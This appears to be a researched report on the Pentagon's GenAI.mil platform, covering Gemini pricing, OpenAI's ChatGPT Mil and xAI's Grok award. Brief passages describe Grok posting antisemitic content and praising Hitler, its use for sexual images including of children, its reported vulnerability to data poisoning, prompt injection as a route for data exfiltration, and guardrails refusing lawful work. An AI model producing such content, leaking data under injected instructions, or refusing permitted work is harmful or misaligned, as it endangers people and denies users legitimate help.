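In January 2026, Rugge and Schaeffer called GenAI.mil "an unfinished product". Besides lacking file storage, it could not create images and had no application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to a model. Without an API, a person had to copy data into Gemini from, for example, a logistics program.

Within a few months, Google and the Pentagon added image generation, through a Google model called Nano Banana, and the ability to share a copy of a chat with colleagues. The Gemini models also changed, and Schaeffer's later review mentions Gemini 3.1 Pro and the lighter Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3.1 Pro became generally available on the site in April 2026, after several weeks as a preview. Dahut said that Pentagon users got what was then Google's most capable model eight weeks after commercial customers. The military has often waited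 years for new software, so eight weeks is very fast and gives some support to Dahut's argument for running government work in the commercial cloud.

The new features did not always work. Schaeffer found that image generation failed a noticeable portion of the time and that developers often had trouble connecting through the API. The site analyzed data quickly but could not produce a spreadsheet file, so a user who wanted survey results in Excel had to copy the text and build the table by hand. It also retained nothing from earlier conversations, which Schaeffer thought might be a deliberate security measure.

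These were mostly faults in the software around the model, and a newer version of Gemini would not by itself have fixed them.

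## How the Pentagon pays for Gemini on GenAI.mil

The Pentagon most likely got Gemini for GenAI.mil at 47 cents for the first year, through a discount open to every federal agency rather than through Google's $200 million agreement. Emil Michael gave that price on launch day, and it matches an offer Google had made less than four months earlier. But the launch announcements did not identify the contract, and the funding route remains undisclosed.

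Michael was speaking on TBPN, a live technology talk show whose sponsors include Gemini. A host asked whether the Pentagon was buying Gemini or had a deal that put no burden on taxpayers. Michael answered that Google "gave us a great deal for the first year. It's like 47¢".

### The 47-cent offer

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates government-wide discounts directly with technology companies through its OneGov program. In August 2025, GSA announced that agencies could get Gemini for Government for "$0.47 per agency". The package included the models, search, agent tools, image and video generation, and NotebookLM, a tool for asking questions about a set of documents.

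The Pentagon could apparently buy Gemini through GSA's OneGov offer. *OneGov IT*, GSA's online list of these offers, shows Gemini as available to federal agencies, without limiting it to civilian agencies as it does Amazon's cloud credits. Agencies order through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a set of contracts with prices already negotiated, but must still follow the ordering steps in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, such as obtaining quotes.

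GSA and Google's reseller, Carahsoft, gave different end dates for the offer. GSA announced that it was valid through 2026, and in May 2026 its list still gave December 31 as the expiry date. But Carahsoft's purchase guide, *Gemini for Government via GSA OneGov*, gave September 30, 2026. The September date applied. On September 17, *Anthropic extends $1 per user OneGov deal by a month* (Robles, 2026) reported that Gemini was the only OneGov deal still due to expire at the end of that month. Google then extended it.

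### Per agency or per user?

TBPN Digest's *Under Secretary Emil Michael* (2025), an automated summary of Michael's interview, gives the price as "47 cents per user", but Michael did not say "per user". The summary also describes the launch as being on a "classified, air-gapped" network, but Michael called the network "private", and GenAI.mil handles only unclassified work.

According to the purchase guide, the OneGov price covers a standard setup of 1,000 users, and an agency can add more at no cost during the promotion, so the 47 cents does not depend on how many people use Gemini. After the promotion, the agency must "renew at a per user price".

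If the Pentagon counts as one agency, its first year of Gemini cost 47 cents in total. The Army, the Navy and the many smaller defense agencies might each have to order separately, but a hundred orders would cost only $47. If the price were 47 cents per user instead, the first year would cost $1,410,000 for three million people.

The $1,999,998 that the Pentagon obligated under Google's July agreement was evidently a standard first payment, and nothing suggests that anyone calculated it from the number of Gemini users. The Pentagon obligated the same sum to each of the four companies, more than five weeks before GSA announced Google's price. The larger figure, $1.41 million for Gemini, is misleading because the obligation would cover it and leave $589,998 for other work. Someone who accepted the per-user price could therefore reasonably conclude that the agreement had paid for the website.

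### Could the $200 million agreement be paying?

Some evidence suggests that the Pentagon pays for Gemini through the July agreement. The CDAO signed that agreement and selected Gemini for the website five months later. The agreement covered administrative as well as military uses, and some of the products Google listed under it overlap with what GenAI.mil offers. But eWeek credited the website to the contract without citing an order or a payment connecting the two.

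The evidence for OneGov is more specific. Michael's unusual figure matches the OneGov price to the cent. The Pentagon also launched the service under the name of the OneGov product, Gemini for Government. When the CDAO announced the July agreements, it treated everyday access to AI as separate work and mentioned a partnership with GSA.

Carahsoft has since used GenAI.mil to advertise the offer. In *Transforming Federal AI Adoption*, a post on the reseller's blog, Khalsa (2026) listed GenAI.mil first among examples of federal use and then wrote that "numerous agencies" had taken advantage of the offer. Khalsa did not say that the Pentagon was one of them, and Carahsoft might mention such a famous customer even if it had paid some other way.

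The Pentagon may have used both OneGov and the July agreement to pay for Gemini. The OneGov price includes help with setting up a secure cloud environment, but only to FedRAMP High, the civilian standard. GenAI.mil needed Level 5 authorization and had to work on Pentagon networks around the world. Michael said that Google supplied "a ton of engineers" for this. Google may have borne that cost itself, or the Pentagon may have paid some of it through the July agreement. In the second case, the July agreement would have helped pay to install Gemini, while OneGov covered its use. This is a guess, but it would explain why the two projects look so closely related.

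The contract used to pay for Gemini affects what Google can sell to the Pentagon next. If GenAI.mil is a prototype under the July agreement, its success could qualify Google for a production contract without a new competition. A OneGov order would not qualify Google for such a contract.

Procurement records may not settle the question. Agencies generally have to report a purchase to the federal database only if it exceeds a threshold in the thousands of dollars, so an order for $1.41 million should appear there, but a 47-cent order might not.

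The Pentagon also has to pay for the staff who run the GenAI.mil website, its connections to military networks, security testing, and training, so neither sum is the platform's budget. The Pentagon would pay these costs whatever Google charged for Gemini.

### Why Google would sell so cheaply

Google pays for computing every time someone uses Gemini, so it almost certainly loses money at 47 cents. Michael told TBPN that in return the company gets "3,000,000 more customers" and a chance to learn how they use the product. Sources told FedScoop (*Google’s ‘Gemini for Government’ offers AI platform to federal agencies*) that such low prices seemed meant to speed up adoption and push officials to approve AI tools faster. OpenAI and Anthropic had made their own $1 offers earlier the same month, so Google would have risked losing those customers by charging full price.

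Michael did not expect the discount to last. "We're gonna pay them market rates eventually," he said, adding that the Pentagon wanted its suppliers to succeed. For the first year, the Pentagon could give everyone access without worrying about how many tokens they used each day. Tokens are the fragments of text by which AI companies measure use, and each is about three-quarters of an English word.

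The Pentagon had paid 47 cents for Gemini. Google's later price is not public, but OpenAI's pricing gives a sense of the scale. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) lists the company's standard license fee as $15 per user per month. At that rate, licenses for three million people would cost $540 million a year and exhaust a $200 million ceiling in less than five months. The Pentagon would surely negotiate a discount and might not buy a license for everyone, but even a tenth of that amount would be $54 million a year.

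These introductory prices also make the government's reported savings hard to interpret. In September 2026, GSA credited OneGov's AI agreements with about $1.4 billion in savings for roughly 3.5 million federal employees, or about $400 per employee. GSA did not explain the calculation in its announcement. If GSA compared the promotional prices with list prices, it counted money that many agencies would never have spent. The savings also end when the promotional prices expire.

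### From flat fees to paying by use

In autumn 2026 Google kept its flat price while OpenAI and Anthropic moved to charging by use. *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026) reported that the first extension ended on November 15 and that a second keeps the 47-cent offer open until February 28, 2027. GSA did not immediately respond to Will's questions, and Google declined to comment. When the offer began, *Introducing ‘Gemini for Government’* (Dahut, 2025) promised agencies "transparent pricing". More than a year later, agencies had a series of short extensions and no public price for the period after February 2027.

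The Pentagon may have to settle its own price sooner. The offer gives each agency 12 months at 47 cents. If the Pentagon's 12 months began when GenAI.mil opened, they end around December 9, 2026. The extension lets agencies keep buying at 47 cents, but it is unclear whether an agency that has already used its 12 months can get another 12.

OpenAI's new deal took effect on October 1, 2026, and runs to the end of 2028. OpenAI waives the $15 license fee and takes 50% off the cost of use, with no minimum order. Federal agencies and state, local and tribal governments can use the deal. Laura Stanton, who then ran GSA's purchasing arm, said the first OneGov AI deals had let agencies try the technology before a lengthy purchase. She called paying by use "the next logical step". GSA did not say whether the Pentagon would use the deal for GenAI.mil.

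Anthropic followed with a smaller discount of 40%, according to Wilkinson (2026) in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*. xAI's flat price runs into 2027.

| Company | Introductory OneGov price | Later terms |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $0.47 per agency for a year | Same price, with the offer extended to February 28, 2027 |
| OpenAI | $1 for a year | 50% off use, no license fee, October 1, 2026 to December 31, 2028 |
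| Anthropic | $1 for a year | 40% off use, no minimum purchase, announced October 2026 |
| xAI | $0.42 per department, agency or bureau | Listed expiry date of March 14, 2027 |

Sources differ on whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's $1 prices are per agency or per user. FedScoop reported in August 2025 that both were per agency, but GSA lists OpenAI's as per user, and Robles described Anthropic's as per user too.

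GSA has made a similar change to USAi, its website where agencies can test models from several companies. USAi was free until September 2026, when GSA began charging for it, Will (2026) reported in *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*.

Paying by use can suit an agency whose staff rarely open the tool. For heavy users, the cost depends on how much text the model reads and writes. Suppose an officer asks a question that requires a model to read an entire 300-page manual, or about 200,000 tokens. At an illustrative price of $2 per million tokens, reading the manual once costs 40 cents, which is nearly the price of a year's access for a whole agency under the OneGov offer. OpenAI's discount would reduce the cost to 20 cents, but a thousand officers each asking one such question every working day would still cost about $50,000 a year.

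The Army has already had trouble predicting its AI use. In July 2026, *US Army forced to reinstate limits on AI token usage* (Hale 2026) reported that soldiers had used up their allowance faster than expected. According to an email quoted in *U.S. Army finds out unlimited isn't* (Weisberger 2026), the Army's chief information officer had announced unlimited tokens in May, and the supply ran out by mid-June. Weisberger put the annual supply at 100 million tokens, which seems too low, since it would give each of a million people only about 75 words a year. Neither article linked the shortage to GenAI.mil, but the Pentagon would face the same budgeting problem there if it began paying by use.

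### Dependence on one supplier

A low price in the first year can make it expensive to switch to another product later. While Gemini was the only model on GenAI.mil, staff learned how it responded and built agents in Google's Agent Designer. They could easily copy an agent's written instructions into another company's product, but they would have to upload the reference documents again, test the results and correct whatever the new model did differently. Offices that had connected their own software to Gemini would also have to change those connections. The more work switching would take, the more Google could charge before offices decided to leave.

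GSA denies that OneGov creates this kind of lock-in, arguing that it standardizes prices and leaves agencies free to choose their products. That is true when an agency first buys, but the argument does not address the cost of switching a year later, after thousands of people have built their work around one product.

The Pentagon's own answer was to add more models. Michael said at the launch that he wanted all four companies on the website so that the Pentagon would benefit from their competition. ChatGPT and Grok joined in August 2026, after Gemini had been the only model on the site for almost nine months. A Pentagon official told Vincent at the time that the department was building "an architecture that prevents AI vendor lock".

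The new models give the Pentagon more bargaining power. Someone who uses Gemini to summarize a memo can do the same in ChatGPT on the same website with almost no retraining, so Google can't raise its price much for that kind of work. Google has more leverage where offices rely on agents or connected software. Competition is unlikely to bring back the 47-cent price once the companies stop subsidizing their government customers, because they all have to pay for computing.

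## OpenAI's agreement and ChatGPT Mil

OpenAI and the Pentagon described their June 2025 agreement differently. The Department of War's award notice covered "both warfighting and enterprise domains", while OpenAI (2025) wrote only of transforming the Pentagon's "administrative operations". It suggested, for example, that AI might improve how service members and their families get health care, help officials examine data on programs and purchases, and support "proactive cyber defense".

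The descriptions are compatible, since cyber defense can protect a payroll system or a unit in combat. But OpenAI did not mention any battlefield use, and the Pentagon's notice did not specify any use. Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* quotes a CDAO official as saying the project would "prototype agentic workflows" that went beyond the Pentagon's existing language models. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's national security lead, said the CDAO was also creating a framework for using the company's expertise on other problems.

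OpenAI cited a trial in Pennsylvania's state government to show what such tools could do for public employees. It said ChatGPT had saved participants about 105 minutes a day on routine tasks. OpenAI did not explain in the announcement how the savings were measured, and results from a state office are only a rough guide to what a military office could expect.

### What OpenAI's policies said about weapons

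OpenAI required every use under the agreement to be consistent with its usage policies. A company official told Breaking Defense that these policies "prohibit its use for the development or use of weapons".

That was much narrower than OpenAI's earlier rule, which prohibited "military and warfare" uses altogether until January 2024. EEDesignIt's *OpenAI Changes ‘Military and Warfare’ Usage Ban Wording* reported that OpenAI then deleted the phrase but kept its warning against using the services to "develop or use weapons". A spokesperson, Niko Felix, said OpenAI wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply. The old wording would have made it hard for OpenAI to accept an award for prototypes in "warfighting".

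Under the 2025 condition, the Pentagon could presumably test a model on medical appointments or on spotting intruders in a network, but not on designing a missile. The condition is harder to apply to work such as planning ammunition deliveries, which arguably helps someone use a weapon. OpenAI's announcement did not address this kind of work.

OpenAI's public policy became even less suited to a military customer four months after the award. Its *Usage policies* (2025), effective October 29, prohibit "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons". Read literally, this would stop a contracting officer from using ChatGPT to draft a request for bids on rifles, even though OpenAI had named acquisition data as one of the agreement's subjects. The agreement is unpublished, so it is unclear whether it was subject to the October policy or only to the version in force at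 signing.

### No prototype named

In February 2026, eight months into the agreement, OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) still called the work a "pilot program" on how AI could transform the Pentagon's operations. The company wrote that it had announced the pilot "earlier this year", evidently meaning June 2025. Neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon named a finished prototype for health care, acquisition or cyber defense in their February announcements, or in August, when ChatGPT reached GenAI.mil. The original notice gave a completion date of July 2026, but the Pentagon had by then extended the agreement to June 2027.

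OpenAI has other military work that could be mistaken for a result of this agreement. It has a project with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency to help cyber defenders, which it lists separately from the CDAO pilot. US Cyber Command signed its own one-year agreement with OpenAI in October 2025 for "AI platform training". HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HB00012690001* shows that Cyber Command committed $3.5 million to it, well above the roughly $2 million on record under the CDAO's agreement.

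The Pentagon may have working prototypes that it has not publicized. It would have good reason to keep quiet about a network defense tool, but less reason to hide one that helps military families book medical appointments.

### The February 2026 deal

GenAI.mil listed ChatGPT as coming soon when it opened in December 2025, but OpenAI had not yet settled the terms. OpenAI and the Pentagon announced their deal on February 9, 2026. Albergotti (2026) reports in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* that OpenAI had deliberated for months over whether employees would accept it. The Pentagon wanted the model to be available for "all lawful uses", with no further limits set by the company. One person familiar with the discussions told Albergotti that some employees favored a deal partly because they did not want to give Grok an advantage.

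OpenAI accepted the standard. Jeans and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that the company had agreed to remove many of its usual restrictions on users but kept some guardrails. Albergotti reported that the remaining guardrails were the standard ones in the public version of ChatGPT, and that Google and xAI had gone further by removing some restrictions from their models.

A usage policy is a rule for the customer, which a company can enforce by cutting off access, while a guardrail is part of the software and can make the model refuse a request even if the contract permits it. For example, the "all lawful uses" standard allows a contracting officer to use ChatGPT to draft a request for bids on rifles, but ChatGPT might still refuse, and the officer would have to rephrase the request or switch to Gemini. The guardrails could therefore hinder lawful work without giving OpenAI any right to decide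 what the military does.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Jeans and Seetharaman that the February deal applied only to unclassified use through GenAI.mil, and that any wider use would need a new or modified agreement. The deal therefore may not have changed the rules for the 2025 prototype work. OpenAI later reached a separate agreement for classified networks.

### Why it took until August

In *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, the Pentagon promised to make OpenAI's models "readily available" to all three million personnel but did not say when. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon adding ChatGPT to its enterprise generative AI platform* noted that the Pentagon had not addressed the risk of data leaks or factual errors.

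At a technology conference in Virginia on June 16, Mohammed Husain, who leads delivery of OpenAI's cyber work, said, "I think we’re going live extremely soon" (Edwards, 2026, *OpenAI to Launch ChatGPT on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in July*). He expected to make a broader announcement in early July. The Pentagon's version, which it calls ChatGPT Mil, launched on August 31, about eight weeks late.

Neither side explained the delay when the service launched. Security approval is the most likely cause, because Digital Watch's *ChatGPT set to join Pentagon’s GenAI.mil platform* reported that the July date depended on Level 5 certification.

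But security testing explains only part of the wait since December. Tucker reported that work on a version for controlled unclassified information began in February, the month of the deal. The terms of use apparently caused the first two months of delay, and engineering and testing took almost seven months more.

### What the testers had to establish

Much of the testing concerned the computing environment around the model. "It's engineered in a way to be separate from the commercial model," a defense official told Tucker, because the Pentagon does not allow controlled unclassified information on a commercial one. A former official who took part in such tests called the process "arduous". Engineers have to find enough computing power, track users and their individual security conditions, assemble the data the model will use, and anticipate what people will ask of it.

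The system then has to satisfy two agencies. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the Pentagon's network infrastructure, builds the environment. The National Security Agency looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out.

The former official gave no examples of the risks. If a supply officer pastes in a list of spare parts, the text could reach the systems that serve ordinary ChatGPT customers, or a colleague without permission to see the list could retrieve it by asking the right question. The danger of a model getting out depends on what it can do. A model that only writes replies has few ways out, but prompt injection might cause one that can run code or open files to send data elsewhere.

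The Pentagon did not publish its test results with the launch announcement, so outsiders can't tell which of these attacks the testers tried. Level 5 doesn't cover the accuracy of answers, so the Marine Corps' 2024 guidance to "distrust and verify all outputs prior to use", quoted by Breaking Defense, still applies to ChatGPT Mil.

### ChatGPT Mil at launch

The Department of War listed four main features in its launch release: chat, files, projects and custom GPTs. Users can ask questions in chat and upload documents as files. A project keeps the files and conversations from a long piece of work together. A custom GPT is a reusable version of ChatGPT that a user sets up with saved instructions and reference documents.

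A person familiar with OpenAI's work told Vincent that staff could use the service for recurring tasks such as filling out travel forms. For example, a clerk who handles a unit's travel claims could create a custom GPT, upload the travel rules and a blank form, and write, "Ask for any missing dates or receipts. Fill in every line and show the arithmetic."

A sergeant then returns from a four-day trip with a receipt for a $380 flight and a bill for three hotel nights at $140 each. In this example, the rules allow $80 a day for meals, but only three-quarters of that on the first and last days. The custom GPT should therefore enter $420 for the hotel and $280 for meals, for a total claim of $1,080 including the flight. If it misses the lower rate for the first and last days, it will enter $320 for meals and the claim will be $40 too high. The clerk can catch the error quickly because the arithmetic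 is on the screen.

Setting up the instructions takes work, so the clerk saves little time on the first claim and more on each one after that. The Pentagon announced no connection to its travel system, so the clerk would probably have to copy the figures across. If the Pentagon still barred personal data from GenAI.mil, as it reportedly had in December, the clerk would also have to leave the sergeant's home address and bank details out of the chat and add them to the form by hand.

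Projects spare users the repeated uploads that early reviewers of Gemini on the site had complained about. ChatGPT Mil also has a feature called Offline Search. Vincent's source said it gives detailed citations and that the system can refresh it as new information appears. The name suggests it searches a stored collection instead of the live web. If so, an answer about a recent rule change would depend on the date of the last refresh.

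OpenAI suggested mostly administrative uses. One of its officials told Tucker that logistics staff might reconcile supply records with maintenance updates or draft transportation requests, and that Northern Command, which defends North America, might plan disaster relief with civilian agencies. OpenAI and Pentagon officials both said they did not want to use the models on GenAI.mil for combat. OpenAI also gave a practical reason, which was that ChatGPT needs a network connection and a great deal of computing power. At least for now, then, the Pentagon's phrase "tailored to warfighter needs" refers mainly to administrative work.

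ChatGPT overlaps heavily with Gemini in this kind of work. The defense official who spoke to Tucker preferred Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for "text-based work", but that was one person's preference. *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, an article republished by the Air Force's Personnel Center, recommended using the additional models to get "a first, second and third opinion". Disagreement between models can expose a mistake, but agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is correct, since companies train their models on much of the same public text. A clerk with a travel claim would do better to check the rule.

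### What was left for later

The Pentagon said it would add other features "over time" but did not name them. The launch list did not include agents that can act in other software, though the CDAO official had spoken of "agentic workflows" when OpenAI won its award. A custom GPT can prepare the sergeant's claim, but nothing in the announcement suggests that it could file it and follow up if the finance office rejected the claim.

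ChatGPT Mil opened with GPT-5.4 Terra, and Vincent's source said GPT-5.6 Terra would follow soon. Digital Watch noted that Amazon was already selling access to GPT-5.5 in early June, so the Pentagon's version was almost three months behind on the day it launched. Google had taken eight weeks after Gemini 3.1 Pro's commercial release to bring it to GenAI.mil. The gap hardly matters for travel claims, but it could for long documents or difficult analysis, where newer models tend to improve most.

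### Data terms compared with Gemini's

OpenAI and Google made similar promises about the Pentagon's data. Google said it would never use data from the platform to train its "public models". OpenAI said data would stay inside the government environment and that it would not use the data to train or improve its "public or commercial models".

The added word "commercial" makes OpenAI's promise somewhat broader, since a company can sell a model to businesses without offering it to the public. Neither promise clearly covers a model built only for the government. OpenAI might build one, since in 2025 it offered agencies custom national security models "on a limited basis". The Pentagon might want such a model trained on military documents, but it is unclear from the promise's wording whether OpenAI would need permission to do this.

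When ChatGPT Mil launched, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported more simply, in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to*, that it would keep data within its environment and not use it for training. This wording may reflect stricter terms, or it may just shorten the February promise. In February, OpenAI did not say how long the system would keep prompts or who could read them. Google had not said either when Gemini launched.

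### Which contract covers ChatGPT Mil?

The service most likely operates under the February 2026 deal, but the contract behind that deal is not public. It could be a new agreement or a change to the June 2025 agreement.

The change in the terms of use is the best evidence that the original agreement did not cover the service as it stood. In June 2025 OpenAI required the Pentagon to follow its usage policies, but in February 2026 it accepted all lawful uses. OpenAI's spokesperson also referred to "this week's agreement" as having its own scope, and the company's announcement described GenAI.mil as "building on" the CDAO pilot, which suggests that it saw them as two projects.

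In its August release, the Department of War called the launch of ChatGPT Mil "the adoption phase of an enterprise partnership" that it had established with OpenAI in 2025. That partnership is most likely the June agreement, and "adoption phase" resembles the step from a prototype to production. But the Pentagon did not announce a production contract or cite an agreement number, and officials often use "partnership" loosely.

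The award record does little to show whether the CDAO added ChatGPT to the agreement. The extension, which added one dollar, was on record by March 31, 2026, seven weeks after the February deal. That dollar could have been for ChatGPT, since it matches OpenAI's introductory price under OneGov. The match is probably a coincidence, because HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012* still describes only the original prototype work.

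A OneGov order is also possible, since GSA (2025) opened OpenAI's discount to federal agencies in general. But no public remark like Michael's 47-cent comment about Gemini suggests one for ChatGPT Mil, and neither the Pentagon nor OpenAI mentioned GSA when they announced the service. A standard OneGov license also might not cover the cost of building a separate version for the Pentagon, though OpenAI may have paid for that itself to win three million potential users.

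Public spending data may not show whether the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil to its June agreement with OpenAI or the two signed a new one. Poulson, writing about OpenAI's Cyber Command contract, explained that prototype agreements do not have to appear on USASpending.gov, the government's main spending website. The older federal procurement database lists many of them, but Poulson reported that the Trump administration had begun phasing out anonymous access to it. An addition to the June agreement might appear as a later edit to its record, but anyone looking for a new agreement would first need its number.

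## xAI's agreement and Grok for Government

The Pentagon's contract notice of July 14, 2025, lists AIQ Phase LLC where the CDAO's announcement lists xAI. Both almost certainly refer to the same award, because the CDAO picked four companies and signed four agreements, and the other three agreements are in names that plainly belong to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. xAI (2025) also announced "a new $200M ceiling contract" that day.

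### AIQ Phase

AIQ Phase's ownership is harder to establish. According to HigherGov's *AIQ Phase*, the company dates from May 2024 and registered as a federal supplier in July 2025, the month of the award. The profile lists the company as its own parent and shows no link to xAI.

The most direct evidence of a link comes from a weak source, Ithildin's *xAI*, an anonymous online dossier. It reports that AIQ Phase registered with the government at a Palo Alto address that is also an xAI office. The dossier's supplier codes match HigherGov's, so both describe the same company, and its registration date of July 1 fits HigherGov's. But the dossier also says the registration was activated in November 2025, two weeks before the July award, which is impossible.

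Neither xAI nor the Pentagon has publicly explained the name AIQ Phase. Large companies often set up a company for government work, partly to keep its accounts and security rules separate from their other business. OpenAI and Google both signed through companies with "Public Sector" in their names. Those names are easy to recognize, but a search of federal award data for "xAI" will miss AIQ Phase. In September 2025, DefenseScoop's *Hegseth asked to defend Pentagon's 'uniquely troubling' deal with Musk-owned xAI* reported that there were no public contracting records online for the four deals. xAI's deal was in the Pentagon's daily notices, but it was listed under AIQ Phase, a name few readers would have known.

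### What xAI said it would offer

xAI launched a line of products for government customers on the day of the award. Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* quoted the company as calling it "Grok For Government", although xAI's page now reads "xAI For Government". The line included Grok 4, then xAI's newest model, along with Deep Search, a research tool, and tool use, which lets a model operate other software.

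xAI also promised some customers custom models for national security and science, and applications for fields such as health care. Engineers with security clearances would help install them. Models would "soon" be available on classified systems.

Grok for Government was a catalog for federal, state and local governments, and xAI did not specify which items the Pentagon's agreement covered. At the same time, the company announced that agencies could buy its products through the General Services Administration's schedule, so they could get Grok without the CDAO's involvement.

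The Pentagon told NBC News (*Musk's xAI was a late addition to the Pentagon's set*, 2025) that each of the four companies would begin the prototype work by spending several weeks with Pentagon offices, learning about their problems and choosing possible prototypes. Each would also have to get its models authorized for the networks where the Pentagon wanted to use them.

### Grok's outputs in July 2025

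About a week before the award, xAI updated Grok, and the chatbot began posting antisemitic messages on X, Musk's social network. It praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract* (2025), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, Grok also recommended a second Holocaust to neo-Nazi accounts. The Deep Dive's *Pentagon Awards $200M AI Contract to Musk’s xAI* reported that xAI deleted the posts, apologized and said it had corrected the system.

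The Pentagon told NBC News that "several frontier AI models have produced questionable outputs" during their development. It said it would manage the risks during the prototype work, and that these risks "did not warrant excluding" the models.

Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the think tank Center for a New American Security, saw the episode as a sign of unpredictability that could carry over into government work. If a model writes a commander's daily report from several intelligence sources, the commander needs to know whether it has made something up. Gary Marcus, an emeritus psychology professor and AI critic, called Grok "probably the least safe of these systems" and noted that xAI did not publish the safety reports that other leading companies release with their models. DefenseScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently added safeguards because their models might soon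 help someone make biological or chemical weapons, and that xAI had not mentioned any.

There was also a case for including xAI. Grok scored highly on some difficult tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions written by subject experts. Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which generally takes a middle position on AI regulation, thought the Pentagon benefits from working with as many organizations as possible.

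The Pentagon's reply is reasonable for a prototype that begins with $2 million and a few weeks of discussion. It would not justify giving Grok to three million people, which would require evidence that xAI had fixed the problem and could keep a later update from causing it again.

### How xAI joined the list

Glenn Parham, a former technical lead for generative AI at the CDAO, told NBC News that work on the program began in October 2024, under President Biden, and at first focused on more established companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Parham helped negotiate deals at the office until March 2025. He said nobody there had talked to X or xAI by the time he left, and that xAI's inclusion "kind of came out of nowhere".

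xAI therefore seems to have entered the program between March and July 2025. Musk was in government for part of that time. He led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an effort to cut federal spending that ended many contracts, and left at the end of May. Ithildin cites a Reuters report from that month that DOGE staff had been pushing agencies to adopt Grok. If that is right, people working under Musk were promoting his product inside the government, though the dossier does not connect them to the CDAO's award.

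The politics of that summer make it harder to explain the agreement as a favor to Musk. In *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*, Mathews (2025) noted that President Trump had threatened in June, during a public quarrel with Musk, to cancel his companies' government contracts. An official who wanted to please the president in July had little reason to give Musk a new one. But xAI still had connections, and Katie Miller, a former ally of Musk's in the administration and the wife of Trump's deputy chief of staff, had joined the company and was promoting Grok to the government.

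Parham's account is good evidence that xAI was a late addition, but it can't explain why the CDAO added the company, since he had left by then. The CDAO did not answer NBC News's written questions about the choice.

### Questions from Congress

Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, called the award "wrong" and "dangerous" in a floor speech that week and demanded that the administration explain it. Warren, a Democratic senator and longtime critic of Musk, wrote to Hegseth on September 10. She asked whether officials had discussed the contract with Musk while he was in government and whether it had gone through a "DOGE review". She also asked what work xAI would do, how the Pentagon would use Grok, and who would be accountable if it failed.

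Warren's evidence about the selection came largely from the NBC News story, so the two accounts are not independent. The "former Pentagon contracting official" she cited was evidently Parham. Her office credited "analysts" with saying that xAI lacked the usual reputation or track record for such contracts, but those were the reporters' own words.

Warren also saw no sign that the contract limited Musk's ability to collect and use national security data or information about his competitors. She argued that such data could give xAI an advantage that would make it hard for the Pentagon to switch suppliers later. Whether her concern is justified depends on the text of the agreement, which neither xAI nor the Pentagon has published.

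The Pentagon told DefenseScoop only that it replies to members of Congress directly, so it may have answered Warren in private. xAI did not respond to DefenseScoop, NBC News or Mathews.

### What the competition record can settle

The HigherGov record lists AIQ Phase's agreement as "Competed", with the same procedure and opening payment as the other three agreements. This counts against any claim that the CDAO formally awarded xAI the work without competition or paid it more at the start.

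xAI's late entry is also compatible with a fair competition. If the CDAO published an open call, xAI was entitled to answer it, even if officials had spent months talking to other companies. Limiting the awards to the companies in Parham's early discussions would have been less open.

But an official could mark the agreement "Competed" whether xAI submitted a strong proposal on time or someone senior asked the CDAO to include the company. As with the other three awards, the record does not show how the CDAO chose. The suspicion of improper influence is reasonable but unproven without better evidence, such as officials' messages with Musk and xAI.

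### From the December agreement to the August launch

GenAI.mil listed Grok as coming soon when it opened on December 9, 2025. On December 22, the Department of War announced an agreement to add it, with a first deployment "targeted" for early 2026. xAI's *Supporting the DOW's mission with AI* (2025) called this a "new partnership" with the CDAO. xAI also promised agent tools, an API and models for classified work, as quoted in Blaze Media's *Elon Musk's xAI inks new deal with War Department* (2026).

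Hegseth repeated the plan in a speech on January 12, 2026, at SpaceX's launch site in South Texas. He said Grok would go live on the Pentagon's network that month. Many people first heard of the plan from this speech, three weeks after the agreement was made.

Grok was facing another controversy at the time because people were using it to make sexual images of real people on X. In a letter to Hegseth that March, Warren (2026) cited an estimate of more than three million sexual images, including over 23,000 of children, and investigations by state attorneys general.

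Grok reached GenAI.mil on August 31, the same day as ChatGPT and seven months after the date Hegseth had given. Neither the Pentagon nor xAI publicly explained the delay. Terms of use are unlikely to have caused it, since xAI had reportedly removed some of Grok's restrictions for the Pentagon and later accepted "all lawful uses" in a separate agreement for classified networks.

Security approval is a more likely reason for xAI's wait of thirteen and a half months between award and launch. In July 2025, Parham predicted that xAI would need much longer than its rivals because it had not begun the government's review, which took OpenAI and Anthropic over a year. His estimate of the time was about right, but xAI did not finish far behind its rivals as he expected, at least on this website, because OpenAI had to get a new version of ChatGPT approved.

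Warren suggested another possible cause in her March letter. Citing The Wall Street Journal, she wrote that a classified National Security Agency review had found security concerns particular to Grok. People who tested it for the government reportedly found it more vulnerable than other models to "data poisoning", in which someone corrupts the data a model relies on. According to the same reporting, the Pentagon's head of responsible AI had warned about Grok in internal memos and stepped down partly because safety had become "an afterthought". Warren asked whether the Pentagon had tested Grok as it normally tests what it buys. By approving Grok in August, officials accepted whatever risk remained on an unclassified network, but they did not publish what they had found or what xAI had changed.

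### Starshield AI and the holder of the agreement

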